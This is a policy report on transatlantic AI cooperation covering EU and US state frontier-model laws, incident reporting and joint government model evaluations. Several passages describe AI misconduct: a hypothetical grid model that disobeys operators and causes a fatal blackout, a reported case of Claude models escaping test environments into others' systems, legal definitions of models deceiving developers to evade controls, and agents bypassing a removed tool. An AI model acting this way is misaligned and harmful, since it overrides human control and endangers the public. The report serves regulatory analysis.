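Independence could make European companies less productive. Calcara and Meyers (2026) point out in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that Europe needs to adopt more foreign technology in the short and medium term to become more competitive. Some economists and successful technology companies would rather build products on global AI systems and try to lead in a few fields. The Swedish MEP Jörgen Warborn would protect systems that bear on national security but welcome foreign investment elsewhere, since most of the world's wealth is outside the EU.

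These are good arguments against self-sufficiency, but most of them do not apply to a fallback. A factory in Milan could keep using the best American model, and the Italian government would pay only to keep a substitute ready for services that cannot stop. The cost would rise quickly if the EU extended its purchasing rules to private companies, as the German software company Nextcloud wants.

Europe's slowness is a harder objection to answer. The Commission has postponed the cloud law several times and scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres. Markeviciute doubts that the proposed 12-month limit on permits would speed up construction much, because few builders have the necessary certifications and the law adds requirements of its own. But a government can prepare a fallback without waiting for the law or new data centres, by storing open weights and reserving existing servers.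 According to AI Frontiers, American cloud services are deeply embedded in European public administration, but American models are not yet. That is a reason to start early, because moving a ministry to a different model will probably be harder once its staff have built years of work around the first one.

European governments also disagree about how much independence they want. Warborn would leave most of the market open, while Salla wants the EU to take a more central role in testing each country's dependence. The Irish Times' *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026) argues that Brussels is moving in the right direction but could push national governments further. The disagreement is worse on export controls, which national governments still largely control because they touch on national security. Calcara and Meyers report that some governments have told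 the Commission it has "no role to play" there.

No single government can veto the cloud law, because the EU's ordinary legislative procedure requires only a qualified majority of member states. Each government would still choose the protection level for its own services, so Poland might let an American company host a system that France reserves for European companies. Protection would be inconsistent across the EU, but France would still have its fallback.

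Governments that agree could also go ahead together. AI Frontiers proposes that European countries pool their purchasing with partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, much as four European countries did to build the Eurofighter jet. The Eurofighter arrived years late and well over budget, and joint AI purchasing could run into similar problems, but sharing a stored model and some servers should be easier than designing a fighter.

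### Calcara and Meyers on legacy chips

Calcara and Meyers wrote their paper in April 2026, before the shutdown. They would like the EU, the United States and other democracies to eventually form a club that shares the costs of economic security and gives up one-sided bargaining. They think this is unrealistic now because American policy is unpredictable, European governments disagree about China, and Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests.

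They give several examples of unpredictable American policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American controls. By July it had reversed the ban, reportedly in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing performance, for a 25% fee. A European government that had restricted its own companies' sales to China to support the April ban would have looked foolish by December.

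Europe can also suffer from a dispute it has no part in. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by businesses on its restricted list. China responded by limiting exports of rare earths worldwide, which hurt European manufacturers too. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to suspend both measures, in talks that did not include the EU.

The EU and the United States cooperated much better against Russia than they have on China. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they drew up a common list of restricted goods and coordinated their sanctions. They had the same aim, which they lack on China.

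Calcara and Meyers therefore recommend starting with legacy chips, the older, simpler chips used in cars and household appliances. The US and the EU both have companies that make these chips and companies that need them. If Chinese manufacturers flooded the market and drove out other suppliers, American and European carmakers would depend on China for essential parts. Joint measures could prevent that and might convince Washington that the EU is more than a customer. Even here, interests do not match perfectly, because carmakers benefit from cheap Chinese chips as long as they can get them.

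On AI, Calcara and Meyers suggest regular talks to avoid surprises, joint planning for crises, and a small informal group on export controls. The group would share information about risks such as chip smuggling and try to enforce the rules in similar ways.

### Child safety and public-interest research

The German Marshall Fund's analysts look for common ground further from national security. In December 2025 the fund took three American state lawmakers, one Republican and two Democrats, to meet officials and legislators in Paris and Brussels. Child safety was the clearest point of agreement. The resulting paper proposes a regular dialogue on child safety and on "red lines", uses of AI that governments should not accept, such as social scoring. For example, legislators could share audit results and compare ways to check a child's age without collecting too much personal data.

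Three lawmakers with an interest in technology are a small and favourable sample. But the idea has one practical advantage. US states pass much of the country's AI legislation, so a Virginian delegate and a French MEP can learn from each other's laws even while the White House and the Commission are quarrelling.

GMF's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* makes a similar case for research in the public interest, such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting. American and European patients differ, so a model trained on both groups should work for more people. Privacy law makes it difficult to combine their records, but a method called federated learning avoids the need to:

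1. A central server sends the same model to each hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records.
3. The hospitals send back the changes to the model and keep the records.
4. The server combines the changes and sends out an improved model.

Owkin, a French-American company, already does this with hospitals. Even with this method, someone may still be able to identify a patient by combining data sources. The EU and the United States signed an arrangement in 2023 covering this kind of research in health, climate, emergencies, energy and farming, and GMF recommends reviving it.

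### Giambertoni on the value of Europe's assets

In a RAND study, Giambertoni examines which European partnerships would be worth having for the United States as AI develops. The answer depends on whether the profits go to general-purpose or specialised models, and on how open the best models are. She combines these two factors into four possible futures.

Suppose a hospital pays €100 for software that reads scans, and the software company built it by adding its own medical data and expertise to an American general-purpose model. If only one or two models are good enough, their owners might be able to charge the company €70. If a dozen are good enough, competition might push the price down to €10, and the company would keep most of the rest. The same European data and expertise would be worth far more with a dozen models to choose from.

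A company using a model with open weights does not depend on the model's developer or that developer's government. Europe would be best placed if good models were open and the profits came from specialised products. It would be worst placed if most of the money went to a few closed American models, though American companies would still need ASML's machines.

Because nobody knows which future is coming, Giambertoni proposes tracking the gap in test scores between closed and open models and the difference in profit margins between general-purpose and specialised AI companies. She would adjust three kinds of cooperation as these measures change, but would begin the work on shared testing and lithography now.

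The same measures would be useful in Brussels. A fallback based on open models would stay cheap and good if those models kept up with closed ones. If they fell far behind, the EU would have more reason to train its own frontier model, but doing so would be harder. Giambertoni considers European doubts about depending on the United States neither irrational nor hostile.

### What limited projects would do about access

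None of these projects would have kept Fable 5 available in June. Neither a joint policy on car chips nor a shared set of cancer scans limits the Commerce Department's power over models. Supporters of limited cooperation can reply that small successes build trust, and that Washington will treat Europe better once it sees the benefits of working together.

Calcara and Meyers's own account gives some reason to doubt that goodwill on one subject earns better treatment on another. Poland, Greece and the Baltic states had vigorously supported American security policy, yet the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put them under stricter chip licensing than other EU countries.

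The informal group on export controls would address the problem more directly. If European officials had known that Commerce was considering a worldwide restriction, they could have warned their hospitals and asked for an exemption. But Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, and an informal group could not have made him consult anyone first. Hospitals with a tested substitute could have switched to it without advance warning.

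## Whether American and European rules can fit together

The European Commission refuses to trade European technology law for access to American models. How much the EU loses by refusing depends partly on how far the two sides' rules differ. The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and any leading developer will want customers in all three. From January 2027, a company that sells a frontier model in both Paris and New York will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the state laws.

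These laws require much of the same work. They differ most over whether a government can keep a model off the market.

### The EU's duties for frontier models

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used in training. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

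The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A developer that does not sign it still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers frontier models. A developer that signs takes these steps:

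1. It writes a framework that defines levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level requires.
2. Before release, it examines the model for four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also looks for other systemic risks.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for errors such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities.
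4. It sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.
5. It monitors the model after release and normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

The developer, not the AI Office, makes the decision in step 3. The AI Office might not receive the report until the day the model goes on sale, and it can let a developer acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days late. The public gets a summary only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

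These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stan reports that on 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 AI providers its first requests for information, mostly about safety and copyright.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that grew out of the Commission's November 2025 proposals, did not change those dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications therefore has more time to comply, but the developer of the underlying frontier model does not. The Omnibus also bans apps that make fake nude images of people, from 2 December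 2026.

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. The delay to the framework matters little, because California already requires one.

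The California, New York and Illinois legislatures copied a good deal from one another. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, finds that New York took its language on frameworks and transparency reports from California. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match almost word for word in places.

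Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it secures its weights. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment and how far outsiders took part in it. New York and Illinois also require a summary of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months.

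| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue for the heaviest duties | No minimum | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
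| Outside checks | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | No required audit | No required audit | Yearly audit of compliance |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and thinks they have created a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate for frontier models, because the laws set the same thresholds and require most of the same documents, and a company can meet the different deadlines by keeping to the shortest.

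The state laws cover a narrower set of risks than the EU code. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. This definition excludes manipulation. It probably also excludes a bank break-in where a criminal personally directs the model, because a human is overseeing the attack. The EU code covers both, and the second is close to what worried the Commerce Department about Anthropic's models in June.

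"Audit" also means different things in the EU and Illinois. The EU code expects independent evaluators to test the model, unless the developer can justify going without them. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the state's requirements, so it could find full compliance without judging whether the model is dangerous. To keep the audit independent, Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. New York's final law does not require an audit, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

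The fines differ much more than the duties do. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. New York could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft gives the same two figures for Illinois. A company of that size could treat the American fines as a minor expense, though it might care more about the publicity.

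### Two models and two thresholds

Suppose one developer trains Model A with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains Model B with 2 × 10²⁶. Both companies sell in the EU and in all three states.

Model A is at three times the EU's threshold but only 30% of the states'. Its developer has no duties under the state laws but must meet the full set of European duties, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk. Model B is at 20 times the EU's threshold and twice the states', so all four laws apply.

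Under the state laws, the duties of Model B's developer depend on its revenue. If the company and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, all the duties apply. A start-up that earned $100 million only has to publish basic facts about the model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's section on fines mentions only large developers, so the start-up might pay no fine even if it failed to report an incident. The AI Act has no such revenue test, although the EU code lets small and medium-sized companies report in less detail.

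Model A could also cross the states' threshold later, because New York and Illinois add the compute from further training to the original total. If the developer used another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the state laws would apply.

The tenfold gap between the thresholds would be fairly easy to close, because the Commission can change the EU's number without reopening the AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give developers a quick way to contest it. If the Commission chose 10²⁶, Model A would fall outside the presumption in Europe as well. The EU would also have to watch for smaller models with unusually dangerous abilities,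 which a threshold based on training compute can miss.

### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose a large developer's model, Model B, helps to run the electricity network around Milan. It stops following its operators' commands, damages several transformers beyond repair and causes a blackout, and a patient on a home ventilator dies. The developer learns that its model was responsible at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

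New York and Illinois require a report even though the harm happened in Italy. New York's law covers any model that a company deploys in the state, and neither law's definition of an incident depends on where people were hurt.

| Deadline | Who receives the report | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March | EU AI Office | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's AI office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
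| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Wednesday 31 March | EU AI Office | Update after four weeks if the incident is unresolved |
| 60 days after the incident is resolved | EU AI Office | Final report |

The state laws would also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the blackout still threatened other patients.

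The EU sometimes allows more time than New York. Its code gives companies 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If the patient had died without any damage to the network, the EU's deadline would have been 11 March, a week after New York's.

These differences are a nuisance, but a competent legal department can handle them. New York requires the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The EU's initial report covers most of this and adds the chain of events, the victims and the developer's response. A company that had finished the European report could send most of the same facts to all three states the same day.

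The rules differ more seriously on theft. If someone copied Model B's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days. It would probably not have to tell New York or Illinois, whose definitions cover stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The states' rule is a poor one, because nobody can recall stolen weights and a warning is most useful before someone misuses them.

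Several incidents of this kind occurred in 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar problems. If nobody was hurt, such a case would count under New York's definition only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the EU code, it could count as a cybersecurity breach if it was serious enough, although Latham & Watkins point out that the code's criteria for serious incidents are unclear.

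### The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada

The other G7 members outside the EU ask much less of developers. The United Kingdom has no law specific to frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' agreement. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter cited the institute's recruitment of technical experts as an example for the Commission to follow. Japan asks companies to cooperate with the government under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, but the act sets no fines. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving a voluntary code in place. All three governments support the G7's voluntary Hiroshima code. They have few legal duties to harmonise, but they would benefit from seeing the reports that developers send to the AI Office and the American states.

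### What Washington wants instead

The Trump administration objects to the state laws as well as the European one. It wants Congress to pre-empt the state laws (override them with a federal law on the same subject), but so far this has failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a week later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

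An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026. New York has already opened registration for large developers. The November elections probably made federal pre-emption harder. Echikson and Bologa (2026), in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, expect Democratic control of Congress to give Europe more potential partners on technology regulation, though Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

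The administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which most newspapers covered the next day. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
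2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The six companies had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

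The accord's four layers look a lot like those in the EU code, which also assigns responsibility to managers who run the controls, internal auditors, outside assurance providers where appropriate, and a board committee. Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025 but signed the White House accord, which suggests that it objected to other parts of the code, and presumably to the regulator that would enforce it, rather than to this division of responsibility.

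Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". In November he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law. The law would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

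David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had welcomed the accord as a sign that companies were "accepting responsibility". But he dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. But a federal law could exempt small companies, as the state laws largely do, and a waiting period would most burden the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Sacks would have a better case if the leading developers also controlled the tests.

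### Virkkunen's claim that the differences are small

At a G20 meeting of innovation ministers in North Carolina in September, Virkkunen argued that American courts and state laws lead to the same protections as EU law. She counted hundreds of state rules, according to Stan. Her American host, Michael Kratsios, had just launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

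The court cases that best support her argument are about other technologies. In August, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general and agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. Echikson (2026), in *US Courts Emerge as Tech’s Sheriff*, reports that European regulators agree with that settlement and American action on app stores and online advertising auctions. These similarities are real, but a settlement binds only the company that signs it and usually comes after people have been harmed, which makes it a poor way to deal with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

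The state laws are better evidence for Virkkunen's claim. They require developers to assess in advance many of the same dangers that EU rules cover, and to publish the results. The two sides' general AI plans also resemble each other in tone. GMF's *From Minerals to Memes* (2025) found the word "safety" once in the American AI Action Plan and twice in the EU's equivalent, and concluded that both governments were putting innovation ahead of guardrails.

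However, the White House opposes many of these state laws, and much of its dispute with the Commission has little to do with frontier safety. American officials think European rules for online platforms restrict speech, and the International Bar Association's *Defending democracy* reports that they have called EU digital regulation "foreign censorship". An agreement on how to test models for dangerous biological capabilities would not resolve that dispute over speech.

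The two disputes are starting to overlap. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI now faces both the AI Office's questions about its models and the Commission's rules on content. If Washington retaliated over content, cooperation on safety might suffer too. In June, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for a dialogue with Washington about the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026). Keeping those cases apart from the AI Act would make it easier to agree on frontier models.

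### What a common template could remove

A developer could already write one public document that meets much of what all four laws require. New York and Illinois accept a transparency report within a longer document, such as the "system card" that developers publish with a new model. The same document could serve as the EU's public summary if it included added sections on manipulation and human-directed cyberattacks. The confidential European report would remain separate because it is far more detailed.

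The officials who receive incident reports could also agree on a common form. New York's new office can write its own regulations, so it could adopt a form close to the AI Office's without asking the legislature. It may also pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that does not exclude foreign ones. Illinois's list of recipients includes only state bodies and the federal government.

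Having one report count everywhere would be harder. New York and Illinois let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incidents instead of their own, but not a foreign one. The White House accord would not qualify either, since it sets no standard for reporting incidents. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have gone further by accepting a developer's agreement to follow the EU code as evidence of compliance. So state legislators have at least considered the idea, and it would not require a treaty.

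Secrecy limits what any shared report can include. The state laws let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full text, except for whatever national security law requires a company to withhold. The thresholds in Trump's order of 2 June are classified. If American agencies also classified their test results, a developer might have to leave the most important findings out of its European report.

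### Who may forbid a release

A template cannot determine who has the power to stop a model. None of the three states can refuse permission because a model is dangerous. The rules in New York and Illinois look most like a permission requirement, because a large developer must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in either state. But New York's statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

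New York can also fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that can design a new virus, releasing one would break the law. But the release might be lawful if the company first changed the framework and published a justification within 30 days. The state would still have a case if the company had misled the public about the risk.

The European code also leaves the initial decision to the developer, but the Commission can overrule the developer. Since August it has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and to impose large fines if the provider refuses. The US Commerce Department can use export controls to try to stop foreigners from using a model, as it did in June, but those controls do not stop a release to Americans.

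American and European regulators could read the same test results and reach different decisions about a model. If a developer found the risks acceptable, the EU's AI Office could still disagree and have the model withdrawn from Europe while American customers kept using it. Or the AI Office could accept the model and the US Commerce Department could block its export. Sharing evidence would make such conflicts rarer, because officials sometimes disagree only about the facts. It would not help when they disagree about how much risk to accept, or when one government cares more about keeping a model from foreign intelligence services than about giving European hospitals access to it.

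Amodei's law would bring the United States closer to the EU in that both would have a regulator with real power over developers. The American regulator could even stop a model's training, before there was anything for the Commission to recall. But either government could then block a model that a European hospital needed, even if the other had judged it safe.

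## Whether tests and technical standards can be shared

American and European officials need test results that mean the same thing on both sides of the Atlantic before they can compare their judgements of a model. Governments can share testing to different degrees, by asking developers to fill in the same report form, running the same test, or accepting another government's result without repeating the work (mutual recognition). The G7 already has a common form, and ten governments have experimented with common tests. No G7 government appears to have agreed to accept another's results on frontier models.

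### From a test in London to a decision in Brussels

Suppose an American developer is about to release a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into company networks. The test might go like this:

1. The institute chooses 100 hacking tasks, such as recovering a hidden password from a practice server. It decides that solving 40 or more would be dangerous.
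2. It decides how much help to give the model. This includes the wording of the instructions, the software tools, the length of each attempt and whether the developer's safeguards are on.
3. It runs the tasks.
4. A program or another AI model marks the attempts, and staff check a sample.
5. The institute reports that the model solved 45 tasks.
6. The EU's AI Office reads the report and decides whether the model is acceptable in Europe.

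What the AI Office can do with the 45 depends on what the two governments have agreed.

| | What governments must agree on | What the AI Office still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common form | Which facts a report contains | Judge whether the test was any good |
| Common test | Tasks, settings and scoring | Get access to the model and run the test itself |
| Mutual recognition | Which foreign bodies are competent, and how to check them | Decide what to do about the result |

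Mutual recognition saves the most work but requires the most trust. The AI Office would have to believe that the British staff were competent and free from pressure, and know that the developer had not changed the model between the test and its European release. It would also need legal authority to rely on a foreign body. It could accept the British result of 45 and still set its own limit at 50.

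The score is also imprecise. If the tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks the institute could have chosen, chance alone gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the model's true success rate could be below 40%.

### The Hiroshima Process and its report form

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct in October 2023. The code has 11 actions, including assessing risks before release, reporting a model's limits and sharing information about incidents. It had no way to show whether a company that endorsed it was taking any of these actions. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how companies applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

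The OECD tested a reporting form in mid-2024 and launched it in February 2025. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the form as a set of structured questions, built around the 11 actions, about how an organisation manages risk. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Fujitsu and SoftBank. All 13 are American or Japanese. According to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and analysed 25 that September.

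The OECD found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). That finding is about effort and does not make the organisations' reports comparable. The respondents included telecommunications companies, advisory firms and universities as well as frontier developers, and a university's account of its risk management has little in common with OpenAI's. The form is also about practices, so two developers could both truthfully write that they test for hacking ability even if one gave its model ten minutes and no tools and the other gave it a week.

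The OECD warns that a Hiroshima report does not amount to compliance with other frameworks or equivalence to them, so the AI Office has no reason to accept one in place of the report its own code requires. A revised reporting form came out on 2 June 2026, and the OECD (2026) asked organisations that wanted to be in its next review to report by 1 September.

The form would help a foreign regulator more if it included test scores along with the settings that produced them. Government testing institutes agree that report templates make results easier to repeat, but UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records no agreement on how flexible a template should be. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare but may have no place for an unusual test.

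### The network of government institutes

Those institutes belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

The network's members changed its mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, omits the word "safety". The narrower purpose probably makes membership easier for the Trump administration, since measuring a model does not commit anyone to regulating it. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026. Altman's proposed forum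 on testing would duplicate much of the network's existing work.

The members have published three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Subject | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, ability in 14 languages | Reading scores from 73.3 to 82.7 for the same model |
| Multilingual tests, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers |
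| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed models | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking | 46% and 23% average pass rates on fraud and leaks |

The organisers mainly wanted to find out what happens when several governments try to run the same test, and were less interested in the models.

### Why the same model got different scores

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama the same school maths problems. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Llama first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American one. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on answer length. After corrections, Llama scored 96.2% in Singapore's test.

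Debugging could not remove the gap between the teams' scores on the reading test, because no team had made a mistake. They had given the model different amounts of help. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in the United Kingdom's. If the law had set a limit of 80, only the American team would have found the model above it.

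It is hard to define what counts as "the same test". *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guide from the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but not that they always use the same instructions. A prompt that suits one company's model may work poorly with another's, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to find a prompt that works. The AI Office would then have to judge how hard the British institute had tried to find one, which is more difficult than checking that it used the right wording.

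The guide advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one part of the test and report the score from questions they have kept aside. This gives some protection against overstating the model's ability by finding a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions. The guide also advises evaluators to keep full records, including the settings they tried and rejected.

### Languages and automated scoring

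The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the multilingual exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English ones. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages.

The reliability of the scoring also varied by language. A third AI model judged the answers, and human speakers of each language checked its scores. They disagreed with the AI judge on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, a model began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

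Translation can also change what a question tests. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to describe misuse no longer did. The same problem would arise between G7 members whenever a test depends on what is legal. It matters less for hacking or biological weapons, because a working attack is dangerous whatever the local law.

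### Agents, tools and repeated attempts

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of private data, which the institutes ran in nine languages. The two models' pass rates varied by language, one from about 33% to 57% and the other from 14% to 35%. With so few tasks, a pass rate of 46% in one language has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

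A "pass" in this exercise could depend on competence as well as safety. An agent passed a harmful request by refusing it, but failed some harmless requests if it refused or could not work the tools. A clumsy but harmless agent could therefore get a low score, and a regulator who saw only the total might think it was dangerous. Seah and colleagues recommend a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

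Automated scoring was less reliable here than in the earlier exercise. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili and were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as benign. If a judge wrongly passed 20% of all tasks and made no other mistakes, a true pass rate of 46% would appear as 66%.

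For the hacking tests in the same exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two collections of tasks, one much harder than the other. Of the settings compared, the choice of collection had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, the same model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on the easier collection and 11% on the harder one.

Some changes mattered less than the testers expected. In the main statistical analysis, neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agents' tools had a significant effect. When the testers removed the tool for running Python code, the agents often ran it through the command line instead. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered that model's average score on the easier tasks by about 39%.

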